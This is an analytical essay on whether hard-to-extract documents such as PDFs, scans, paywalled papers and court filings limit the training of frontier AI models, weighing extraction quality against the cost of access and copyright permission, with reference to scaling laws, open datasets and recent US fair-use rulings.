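# Are Hard-to-Extract Documents a Bottleneck for Training Frontier AI Models?

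## How models use text, and what makes a document hard to use

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from trillions of words of example text. Developers have taken most of that text from web pages, a supply that is large but finite. Books, scientific papers, court records and reports hold much more, but a lot of it is in files that software reads badly, on paper, or behind a fee or legal restriction. Some people expect the difficulty of getting at this text to limit further progress in AI. Judging that claim requires knowing how developers use text and what keeps a document out of a training set.

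### Tokens and the stages of training

Models read text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that one token is about 0.8 English words, so an 80,000-word book is roughly 100,000 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more likely. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better.

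Most companies don't publish the details of this process. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of one of its models from start to finish. Ai2 pretrained the version with 32 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about six weeks. The next stage was mid-training, which is shorter and uses selected text while the learning rate falls. It took about a day and a half and used 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey, argues that mid-training counters the diminishing returns that noisy text brings late in training.

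Small collections can matter more in mid-training than in pretraining. Ten billion tokens of excellent textbooks would be less than 1% of a pretraining run of several trillion tokens, but could make up a tenth of Olmo 3's mid-training. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues hold back small but valuable sources for the later stage. More than half of their mid-training mix, though, is synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote.

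Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained for one epoch, or full pass, over a collection of about 4 trillion tokens, the 13-billion version for 1.2 epochs and the 32-billion version for 1.5. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best web text at most seven times, because the benefit of repeating text falls quickly after a handful of repeats.

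### How much text a training run needs

The cost of a training run in computation, its compute, is roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for a model of N parameters and D tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore buy a bigger model and less text, or a smaller model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split. One of their three methods fits the loss with a formula:

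L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because human text can't be fully predicted. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The best split between N and D minimises the sum of these two terms while holding N × D fixed. If α and β are about equal, which is roughly what the experiments show, the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is a constant, (B/A) to the power 1/α. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the derivation and shows that, with α near 0.35, a B about 2.85 times as large as A yields the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

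Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

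Their projections show how the need for text grows. A compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters needs 205 billion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²² operations. One with a trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Compute has gone up ten-thousandfold and text a hundredfold, so text grows with the square root of compute. That is slow by comparison, but another hundredfold increase in compute would still call for more than 200 trillion tokens. (Hoffmann and colleagues themselves warn that extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is uncertain.)

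In practice, developers often go far past 20 tokens per parameter. The rule covers only the cost of training, but a company that serves millions of users also pays for every answer. A smaller model costs less to run, so it can be worth training it on much more text than the rule prescribes, a practice called overtraining. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). That is about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 160 billion under the rule. How soon developers run short of text therefore depends partly on what size of model they choose to run for commercial reasons.

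### From web page to training text

Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) turned 96 snapshots of it into a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They checked their choices with ablations, in which they trained otherwise identical small models on different versions of the data and compared the scores.

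The first step after crawling the web is to extract the text from each page. A page arrives as HTML, the markup language of the web, with menus, advertisements and cookie notices around the article. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too much of this clutter in it and ran a better extractor on the raw pages. A model trained on the resulting text did clearly better than an otherwise identical model trained on Common Crawl's version, so extraction affects capability even for HTML, which is an easy format to extract.

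Next they dropped adult sites, kept only pages that a small classifier identified as English, and used rules to remove garbled or repetitive pages. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

Deduplication removed much more. The software cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences and condenses these into 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in any one group, which catches about three in four of the pairs that share 75% of their sequences. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all 96 snapshots at once, only 4 trillion tokens survived and the model barely improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the text that was removed. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model.

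Quality filtering brought the total down to 15 trillion tokens. This step also trades quantity for quality. Deleting every line without closing punctuation raised one benchmark score more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. A set of milder rules raised the score further and removed only about 7%. A much stricter selection, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text, and models trained on it score far higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

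For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and ended with 9.7 billion, under 4%. The size of the raw web is therefore a poor guide to how much usable text it contains.

HTML is comparatively easy to work with because it is a tree of labelled elements, such as headings, paragraphs, lists and tables, so an extractor can remove the menu and keep the article. Extractors still miss usable text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that pooling the output of several extractors yields up to 71% more tokens with no loss in benchmark performance. A PDF is closer to a set of drawing instructions, as Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) explains, so software has to reconstruct headings, columns and reading order. A scan contains only a picture of the page, with no stored characters.

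### Three locks

It is common to speak of all such text as "locked", but the word runs together obstacles that have different remedies.

In a format lock, the developer has the file, but the extracted text comes out garbled or with its tables and formulas destroyed. The remedy is better software, such as Ai2's *olmOCR* (2025), which transcribes page images with a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text).

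A possession lock means that the developer does not have the text, because it exists only on paper or someone charges for access. Getting the text takes money, scanners or agreements rather than better software. Permission is a separate problem, since a developer may have a clean file but no right to train on it because of copyright, a contract or the privacy of the people it describes. Ettinger and colleagues removed 4.9% of their PDF collection at one step because of personal information. They judged each document by whether its type is meant for the public, so a conference paper that names its author's employer could stay, while a bank statement with the same details had to be removed.

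Even specialists can mistake a truncated file for one in a hard-to-extract format. Common Crawl stores each file only up to a size limit, which was one mebibyte until March 2025. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, examined 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl and found that the limit had truncated 23% of the files, which held 63% of the text. One common extraction program opened nearly all the truncated files but usually found no text, and another could not open them. No extractor could have recovered the missing text, because it was never in the archive. The remedy is to fetch the file again from its original address, if it is still there. Hugging Face tried this for 303 million files and retrieved 162 million.

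Three ordinary documents show how the locks combine.

A textbook from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, has no possession lock because anyone can read it. Its format is at worst a nuisance, where there are equations and tables. The obstacle is permission. OpenStax's licence allows copying and adaptation but not commercial use, and UH Libraries' *Intellectual Property, Copyright, & AI* reproduces a notice in the books that forbids training language models on them without consent. It is unsettled whether such a notice binds anyone, since many developers claim that US law permits training as fair use, and courts are still hearing cases. A commercial textbook sold only in print would have all three locks.

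US federal court filings are public records, and the main obstacle to using them is the price. PACER, the courts' online system, gives access to more than a billion documents, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *ECF Release Notes*. The *Electronic Public Access Fee Schedule* (2019) sets the charge at 10 cents a page, capped at thirty pages for a case document. The charge will rise to 12 cents in January 2027, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of North Dakota's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026), and users who run up no more than 40 dollars in a quarter will pay nothing. That exemption helps a person following one case, but not someone who wants the whole archive. If we assume, for scale only, that the average filing is five pages long, a billion filings would cost 500 million dollars at the present rate.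 Some filings also include scanned exhibits, whose format makes the text harder to extract, and some raise privacy questions.

Which locks apply to a journal article depends on the copy. The publisher's version may have all three, if it is behind a subscription, in a two-column PDF full of formulas, and under a copyright that the publisher enforces. The author may also have posted the article on the preprint server arXiv with its source file in LaTeX, a typesetting language that writes every formula in plain characters, which removes the format lock. Ettinger and colleagues used arXiv sources for this reason. Their crawler for other academic PDFs did not bypass paywalls, and it obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. Anyone counting locked documents should therefore check whether an unlocked copy exists elsewhere.

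### When a shortage is a bottleneck

A resource is a bottleneck if spending money on more of it would raise a model's capability by more than spending the same money on chips, other data or better training methods. This definition makes the claim about documents testable, and it is stricter than scarcity because a useful resource can be scarce without limiting progress. The cost of a document includes obtaining it, converting it and clearing the rights. Even an excellent archive may not qualify, because nearly equivalent text is cheaper.

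A text's usefulness can also change as a model improves. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) defines high-quality data as examples that improve the target objective when a developer uses training budget to train the model on them from its current state. Text that helps a weak model may add nothing to a strong one that already has the knowledge.

Part of the test is already routine. To judge a candidate source for mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues mix 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, train briefly while the learning rate falls, and compare the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This measures how much more the source helps than the same amount of additional web text. It doesn't account for what the source cost or whether the money would have been better spent on chips.

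Spending patterns are a cruder signal. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and they would expect the reverse if data became the bottleneck. Low spending on data seems to be weaker evidence against a bottleneck when the problem is permission, because a laboratory cannot spend much on text that nobody will sell.

The bottleneck may also differ between open developers and frontier laboratories. Open developers, who publish their data, depend heavily on Common Crawl. By early 2025 Hugging Face considered that it had effectively exhausted the archive's HTML, so its team turned to PDFs. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) similarly describes processing tens of millions of PDFs to make up for the scarcity of specialised text on the open web. Frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models, may already have text that is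 new to open developers. Penedo and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and that developers often guard their data methods as trade secrets. Frontier laboratories can also pay more. The hypothetical 500 million dollars for court filings is about 180 times the 2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimate for the computing behind their 32-billion-parameter model, and would be out of the question for a project of that size.

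Results on small models also don't necessarily carry over to large ones. When Meta tried finishing Llama 3's training on selected mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved strongly, but the 405-billion-parameter flagship did not improve. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) suggests that the flagship had almost no opportunity to learn from the problems, because its final phase covered only 40 million tokens, in batches of 16 million, with a learning rate close to zero. If so, the result does not show that large models no longer need such data.

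## The argument that locked documents are the next bottleneck

The case for expecting documents to hold back AI has four steps:

1. Developers have already used most of the good text on ordinary web pages.
2. Much of the best text they have not used is in documents, such as books, scientific papers, government reports and court filings.
3. Software extracts text from these documents badly, or at too high a price.
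4. Therefore the next gains in what models can do depend on better extraction.

Few people defend the whole argument. Researchers who build open datasets have argued that web text is running out, that documents contain better text, and that this text is hard to extract. They mostly leave readers to conclude that locked documents are the next bottleneck.

The conclusion that locked documents are the next bottleneck is an inference from three empirical matters: how much good web text remains, how useful document text is, and how well software extracts it. The inference also assumes that nothing else, such as text written by models, can replace the documents, and that poor extraction, rather than ownership or copyright, keeps them out of training sets.

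The argument also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that poor extraction limits frontier models, so a frontier laboratory would gain more from extracting documents than from spending the same money on chips. The weak version is only that documents are a useful source of training data that many developers have neglected. The same facts seem to support both, but a good result from a PDF dataset establishes only the weak version. The strong version also depends on what data frontier laboratories already have, which they rarely disclose.

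### From a shortage of data to a store of documents

The worry about data dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues published their rule that training text should grow in proportion to model size. The blogger nostalgebraist responded with an essay, *chinchilla's wild implications*. According to Villalobos and colleagues, it argued that high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck.

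The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted includes a model-size term, A/Nᵅ, and a text term, B/Dᵝ. A developer who runs out of new text can still shrink the model-size term by building a bigger model, but the text term stays the same. If α and β are equal, the two terms are the same size in a compute-optimal model, so even unlimited growth from there would remove only half of the avoidable loss. The other half would remain until the developer found more text or made better use of the text it had.

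Later in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2026, with median estimates in 2024, and would probably exhaust all language data between 2030 and 2040. If their assumptions held, data would become the main bottleneck and AI progress might slow. They also gave reasons to doubt the projection, including that new algorithms might need less data.

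In that forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of high-quality text by counting books, papers and code and assuming that these made up 30 to 50% of it. Documents were therefore a substantial part of the supply they expected to run out. Their count included up to 170 million papers and 10 to 30 million e-books, with no deduction for files that software reads badly. They left out books that existed only on paper, which they roughly guessed were at least 80% of published books. So the forecast doesn't by itself suggest that PDFs are the bottleneck.

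The 2024 revision by Villalobos and colleagues weakened the connection further. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections. In one mixed collection, raising the web's share to between 40 and 70% improved the results substantially. Villalobos and colleagues now based their forecast on the whole indexed web, and expected developers to use up public text between 2026 and 2032. If filtering can make web text as useful as library text, the claim that the best unused text is in documents needs separate evidence.

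In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

Ai2 extended the argument to file formats in February 2025, when it released its transcription software, olmOCR. In the accompanying paper, its researchers wrote that PDFs could provide "trillions of novel, high-quality tokens" because a great deal of text is not readily available as web pages. They used a model to classify 707 pages from their sample of English-language web PDFs, and it labelled 60% as academic, 12% as brochures and 11% as legal. Such a collection is plausibly richer than the average web page, but whether its text is novel depends on which training set it is compared with.

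After working through the HTML in Common Crawl, Hugging Face's team thought it could get more data only by crawling the web itself or using synthetic data. Then it looked at the rest of the archive and found about 1.3 billion PDFs, more than a thousand times as many as the 1.1 million in the most similar earlier collection. PDFs made up only 0.6% of the crawl, but the team expected them to be worth the effort because they tend to be long and dense. It reasoned that people put more work into a report or a manual than into most web pages, and that more work usually means more information.

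The resulting dataset, FinePDFs, has more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, so Ai2 was right about the quantity. But adding 3 trillion tokens to the 15 trillion in FineWeb would increase the text by only a fifth. With β at about 0.35, that would shrink the B/Dᵝ term by about 6%, whereas doubling the text would shrink it by about 22%. Since the added quantity would make little difference, the case for these documents has to rest on the quality of their text, which the formula ignores by treating all tokens as equally good.

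The argument reached a general audience in February 2026 through a report in The Verge, *How many AIs does it take to read a PDF?* (Dzieza, 2026). Dzieza wrote that models rarely train on PDFs, but that this had begun to change, partly because developers were "increasingly desperate for high-quality data". Duff Johnson, head of the PDF Association, the format's industry body, told him that AI companies had avoided PDFs because they are hard to work with, until they realised how much of the best material was in them.

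Johnson's account comes close to the strong version because it concerns AI companies in general rather than open projects. But the people in Dzieza's report who describe building training data from PDFs work at Ai2 and Hugging Face, and he quotes nobody from a frontier lab. He also reports that the Hugging Face team had to remove a surprisingly large number of horse-racing results before releasing FinePDFs, which is a small warning about quality.

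### Reading a document and training on it

Many complaints about AI and PDFs are about chatbots making mistakes with documents that users give them, which is a different problem. Dzieza opens with the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which the US Department of Justice and a congressional committee released as PDFs. The department's OCR was so poor that its files were nearly unsearchable. When a programmer tried Google's Gemini on them, it worked reliably only on some of the cleanest scans. Edwin Chen, who runs the data company Surge, found in 2025 that even the best models would summarise a PDF when asked to extract information from it, or confuse footnotes with the main text.

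These failures are real, but they are only indirect evidence about training. Someone searching flight manifests needs the right name and date on every page, while a developer preparing trillions of tokens can accept some garbled pages and discard badly extracted documents. Dzieza also distinguishes extraction that is good enough for training from the accuracy that lawyers and engineers demand. Hynek Kydlíček, who worked on FinePDFs, told Dzieza that the problem is solved in about 98% of cases and that he expects fairly fast improvement on the rest.

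Johnson also seems to regard the difficulty as temporary. In the Hindustan Times' *The war against PDFs is heating up*, he argues that nothing prevents developers from building bots that can use PDFs. He has an interest in defending the format, but his point is reasonable. If extraction keeps improving at its recent pace, document formats are unlikely to be a lasting limit on AI, even if they held developers back for years.

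The remaining failures may matter more than their number suggests. Tables, charts and unusual layouts cause many of them, and in a technical report these may contain the information that is hardest to find elsewhere. Ai2 also warns that noisy text can make training unstable or leave the finished model worse. These are good reasons to keep improving extraction. The strong version of the argument also requires evidence that frontier models lack abilities they could learn only from these pages.

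Hugging Face judged that the best method was to have a vision-language model transcribe every page from its image, but running the model on all the PDFs was far beyond the team's GPU budget. The team therefore used the model only on files that seemed to need it, mainly scans, and processed the rest with cheaper software. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could have made a different choice.

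### What closed laboratories may already have

The main objection to the strong version of this argument is that the people who describe PDFs as neglected are open developers. Hugging Face writes only that the open-source AI community had largely ignored the format. A closed lab may have extracted the same documents years ago without disclosing it.

Open developers also neglected PDFs partly for reasons that may not apply to a company with its own crawler. They depended on Common Crawl, whose size limit truncated PDFs far more often than HTML pages. A company that saved whole files from the start would have avoided this problem, and it might also have text that nobody can download now. When Hugging Face tried to download truncated PDFs again from their original addresses, its success rate fell drastically for older crawls because so many links were dead. A company that had stored those files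 could still process them with new software.

Some evidence suggests that closed laboratories wanted document text early on. By 2022 Google and DeepMind had both named books among the text sources for their language models, although neither listed scientific papers as a separate source. Both companies were therefore already looking beyond web pages, but the text could have come from e-books, so this doesn't show that anyone had solved PDF extraction.

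Ai2 found a more direct clue in October 2024, when its researchers were looking for a model to transcribe PDF pages so that they could train a smaller model on the results. They tried several candidates on a small collection of difficult pages, with equations, tables, multiple columns or badly lit photographs of paper. Gemini 1.5 transcribed the pages acceptably, but a high proportion of requests failed with an error labelled RECITATION. The researchers took this to mean that the output was too similar to Gemini's training data, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. When they tried Gemini 1.5 Flash again in February 2025, fewer than 0.3% of requests failed with this error.

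If the researchers interpreted the error correctly, Google had already trained on much of the text in those pages. Its copy was probably fairly clean, because a garbled one would be less likely to match an accurate transcription. This is some evidence against the idea that frontier laboratories had never used these documents.

It is not strong evidence. The same text may also have been on web pages, as scientific articles often are, so a match doesn't show that Google extracted the text from a PDF. The researchers give no exact failure rate for October 2024, and a "high proportion" of a small collection could be a few dozen pages. Their interpretation of the error also depends on how Google's check worked and how close a match had to be.

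The low rate in February 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Google may still have had the documents, because a company can change such a check without changing what the model learned. The rate could just as well have fallen because the test used a different model or a different selection of pages. The paper names only "Gemini 1.5" for the earlier test and the Flash version for the later one. Neither figure shows what OpenAI or Anthropic had. And because Ai2 worked with PDFs from public websites and scans of public-domain books, the errors reveal little about text that was behind a paywall or existed only on paper.

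A defender of the argument can reply that laboratories still pay for documents. Anthropic, for instance, bought printed books in bulk and scanned them, according to a 2025 US copyright ruling. It probably would not have done this if it had already had all the good text it could use.

This seems right as an answer to anyone who thinks closed laboratories have everything. It is weaker support for the claim about extraction, because Anthropic paid mainly for the books themselves and evidently expected to be able to turn the scans into text. The purchase also shows only that the company thought the books were worth their price, which can be true of a resource that isn't a bottleneck. Better evidence for the strong version would be a frontier laboratory that had a large collection of files and the right to train on them, but left them out because it could not extract the text well enough.

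## The view that permission and possession are the real barrier

Another explanation for the missing text is that developers don't have the documents or the right to use them. On this view, software already reads most documents well enough for training, and the hard part is getting them lawfully. If so, better extraction would add little to the supply of text, because most of what remains unused has to be paid for or is subject to a legal claim.

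The best evidence for this view is what AI companies have paid and risked to get documents. They have bought millions of paper books, signed licences with publishers and downloaded pirated libraries. They would hardly have done so if they expected to be unable to extract the text. Converting a page that a developer already has costs about a fiftieth of a cent, going by Ai2's estimate of 190 dollars per million pages for olmOCR.

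### How Anthropic got its books

The best-documented case is Anthropic's, which Judge William Alsup described in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In early 2021, one of the company's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Anthropic then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

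Anthropic later grew less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, often second-hand, which his team bought in bulk from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text.

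This history contains no sign that extraction held Anthropic back. The cleaning that Alsup describes removed small amounts of low-value text, such as headers, footers and page numbers. But the lawsuit was about copyright, so neither side had much reason to put extraction errors on the record. The books at issue were also novels and narrative non-fiction, which are among the easiest to scan, and engineering manuals might have been harder.

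Alsup also found that Anthropic had become convinced that books were the most cost-effective route to a world-class model. Without them, it would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, or electricity for extra training. This finding nearly meets the test for a bottleneck, but it isn't proof, because Alsup had to accept the authors' version of disputed facts at that stage, and they wanted to show that their books were valuable. Anthropic also put only a fraction of its scanned books into the training mixes he describes, which makes a severe shortage seem unlikely.

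### What the courts have allowed

US copyright law lets people copy a work without its owner's permission if the copying counts as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. Alsup applied these factors separately to each thing Anthropic did with the books.

He held that training was fair use because the model learned from the books in order to write new text, and no one alleged that it gave users copies of them. Scanning the purchased books was fair use on the narrower ground that each digital copy replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought and destroyed, and stayed inside the company. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even if some of them were later used for training, and Anthropic would still be liable if it bought copies afterwards.

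The ruling therefore supports only half of the view that permission and possession are the barrier. A US developer who can rely on it needs to own a lawful copy of a book, but does not need the author's permission to train on it. The remaining barrier is the cost of buying and scanning the book.

It is uncertain how long developers can rely on it. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the developer, in a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs needed strong evidence of harm to the market for their books, and they had none. But Chhabria warned that a flood of competing machine-written works could defeat a fair use defence in a better-prepared case, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate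 Ruling* (2026). Alsup had rejected the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing books.

No appeals court has reviewed either decision, and the Bartz settlement means that none will review Alsup's (Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*). In July 2026 Chhabria made the Kadrey plaintiffs wait to appeal until he could send the question to the appeals court together with other cases (Weld, *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'*, 2026). Meanwhile, they are pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them over BitTorrent (National Law Review, *AI vs. Authors Update*, 2026). Textbook authors have also brought a proposed class action against Meta (Law360, *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over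 AI Training*).

*Just Take the Cash* (2026), from the newsletter aicentral, reports that there are about 125 active copyright cases against AI developers in the US and abroad, and that most of the surviving claims concern how the developer got the works. This fits the view that possession is now the main legal difficulty.

### What the settlement price measures

Alsup had ordered a trial on the pirated books, but Anthropic settled in August 2025, before the trial began. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic pays 1.5 billion dollars for 482,460 works, or about 3,109 dollars per work before fees and costs, about four times the usual statutory minimum of 750 dollars. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3%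 of the works.

According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement site, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November 2026, at about 70% of each award. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) puts that first payment at $2,203.56 a book, which implies a full award of about $3,150. According to the same report, Anthropic's stock-market flotation makes the last instalment due within 30 days. Two pending appeals challenge only the lawyers' fees, according to *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026).

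The 3,109 dollars per book is better understood as the cost of having pirated the book than as the price of training on it. The payment doesn't buy a licence. It settles claims about past copying for training, up to 25 August 2025, but authors can still sue over what the models write and over anything Anthropic does later. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, so it has to buy those books if it wants them in a future model. It told the court that no part of the two pirate collections covered by the settlement was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

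The price per work also depends on which books qualified. Only books with a standard identifier and a timely US copyright registration were eligible, so the list is much shorter than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Divided among all those copies, many of them duplicates, the settlement comes to about $214 per copy.

The cost of administering the settlement may be a better guide to the difficulty of getting permission. In the court record, the company doing this work estimated its expenses at about 15 million dollars, or 31 dollars a work. For that money it drew on the records of more than 170 publishers, several authors' organisations and commercial databases, wrote to 594,945 possible owners, and set up a process for handling their claims and disputes. Anyone seeking licences for the same books would have to do much of this before paying for any of them. Anthropic argued in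 Bartz that making such deals would cost more than it expected to gain from them, but Alsup thought the evidence could support either side.

### Court filings and legal summaries

For federal court filings on PACER, the price is public and the legal position is fairly simple. Fees are capped, so a single filing costs at most 3 dollars at the present rate, and judges' opinions are free. The fee schedule also lets courts exempt academic researchers, charities and people who cannot afford to pay. But a researcher needs a defined project with no commercial purpose, and nobody may sell documents obtained under an exemption. An AI company therefore could not use these exemptions to build a training set.

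An AI developer could use the RECAP archive, run by the non-profit Free Law Project. People who install RECAP's browser extension automatically share a copy of each document they buy on PACER, and anyone can then read it for free. The archive holds millions of documents, a small fraction of what is on PACER. Lawyers, journalists and researchers chose which documents to buy, so well-known disputes are probably over-represented and routine bankruptcies under-represented. This may be an advantage for training a language model, since routine filings repeat the same forms.

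Lawyers may hold copyright in the briefs they write, so paying a fee doesn't resolve every copyright question. Still, a New York court ruled in 2014 that Westlaw's publisher had made fair use of lawyers' briefs by adding them to its legal database. Alsup cited that decision with approval.

The editorial material that companies add to court documents is much harder to use. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a competing search tool, but Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused to license its content, as Legal 500 recounts. ROSS hired a contractor, which used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos, and Thomson Reuters sued.

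On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether training an AI system was fair use, and it ruled against ROSS. The judges agreed that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright, according to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. They gave weight to the fact that ROSS was building a direct competitor and could have trained on the opinions themselves, which were free. They wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. The case now goes back to Delaware for a trial on damages and the remaining issues, although ROSS has closed.

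The judges also counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains. Alsup had assumed that a similar market for books could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. The Third Circuit did not decide whether its reasoning applies to language models, because ROSS's tool only found existing passages and did not write anything. If other appeals courts apply its view of market harm to language models, owning a copy may no longer be enough.

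ROSS is a clear example of permission being the barrier, since its contractor had the headnotes and could read them easily. It is a weaker example of a bottleneck, because the law that the headnotes summarise was free and a modern language model could probably write adequate summaries from it.

### Scientific papers

Prices for scientific papers are harder to find because publishers negotiate them privately. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would make an initial payment of more than 10 million dollars for access to some of its content. Wiley, another academic publisher, reported 23 million dollars from a single agreement with an unnamed technology company. Neither publisher disclosed how many papers were included, so any estimate of the price per paper relies on a guess. If 10 million dollars covered a million papers of ten pages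 each, a page would cost a dollar, or about 5,000 times as much as converting it. If it covered five million such papers, a page would cost about 1,000 times as much as converting it.

Alsup's ruling is probably less useful for journals than for books. A company that buys a printed book owns it and can cut it up, but a journal subscription usually gives access under a contract, which can forbid bulk downloading or training. Fair use is a defence against a copyright claim but may not be one against a claim for breach of contract. A company could avoid the contract by buying and scanning printed back volumes, but some journals exist only online.

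Open access only partly removes this barrier, because many free papers don't come with permission to reuse them. *The State of OA* (Piwowar, Priem and colleagues, 2018) estimated that at least 28% of scholarly articles were free to read, rising to 45% for those published in 2015. The most common kind, called bronze, is free on the publisher's website but has no open licence, so the publisher can withdraw it or object to copying. Even on arXiv, many authors choose a licence that lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives nobody else permission to reuse it. The lack of permission may not matter to a developer that relies on fair use, but it does matter to one that wants to publish its dataset.

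### Access costs and conversion costs compared

At 190 dollars per million pages, converting one page costs 0.019 cents. Downloading a page from PACER costs 10 cents, about 526 times as much, and the ratio will be about 632 once the fee rises to 12 cents. The fee cap lowers the ratio for long documents. A 300-page filing costs 3 dollars to download and 5.7 cents to convert, a ratio of 53. Even if conversion cost ten times Ai2's estimate, an uncapped page would still cost about 50 times as much to download as to convert.

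For books, the result depends on whether one uses the price of a used copy or of a licence. The table below gives costs for 100,000 books of 300 pages and about 80,000 words each, which is roughly ten billion tokens, or a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training. The used price of 10 dollars a copy is an assumption, consistent with Alsup's "many millions of dollars" for millions of books. The licence price comes from HarperCollins, which in 2024 proposed three-year licences for some of its non-fiction at 5,000 dollars a title, split equally between author and publisher.

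| Cost | Per book | 100,000 books | Multiple of conversion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to text | 5.7 cents | $5,700 | 1 |
| Used copy, before scanning | $10 | $1 million | 175 |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,109 | $311 million | 55,000 |
| Three-year licence | $5,000 | $500 million | 88,000 |

Access costs far more than conversion in every row, so even a large fall in the price of extraction would hardly change the total cost of text that someone sells. This is the strongest point in favour of the view. The gap between the cost of a used copy and the cost of a licence, about 500-fold, is just as important, and it depends almost entirely on whether courts continue to accept Alsup's reasoning.

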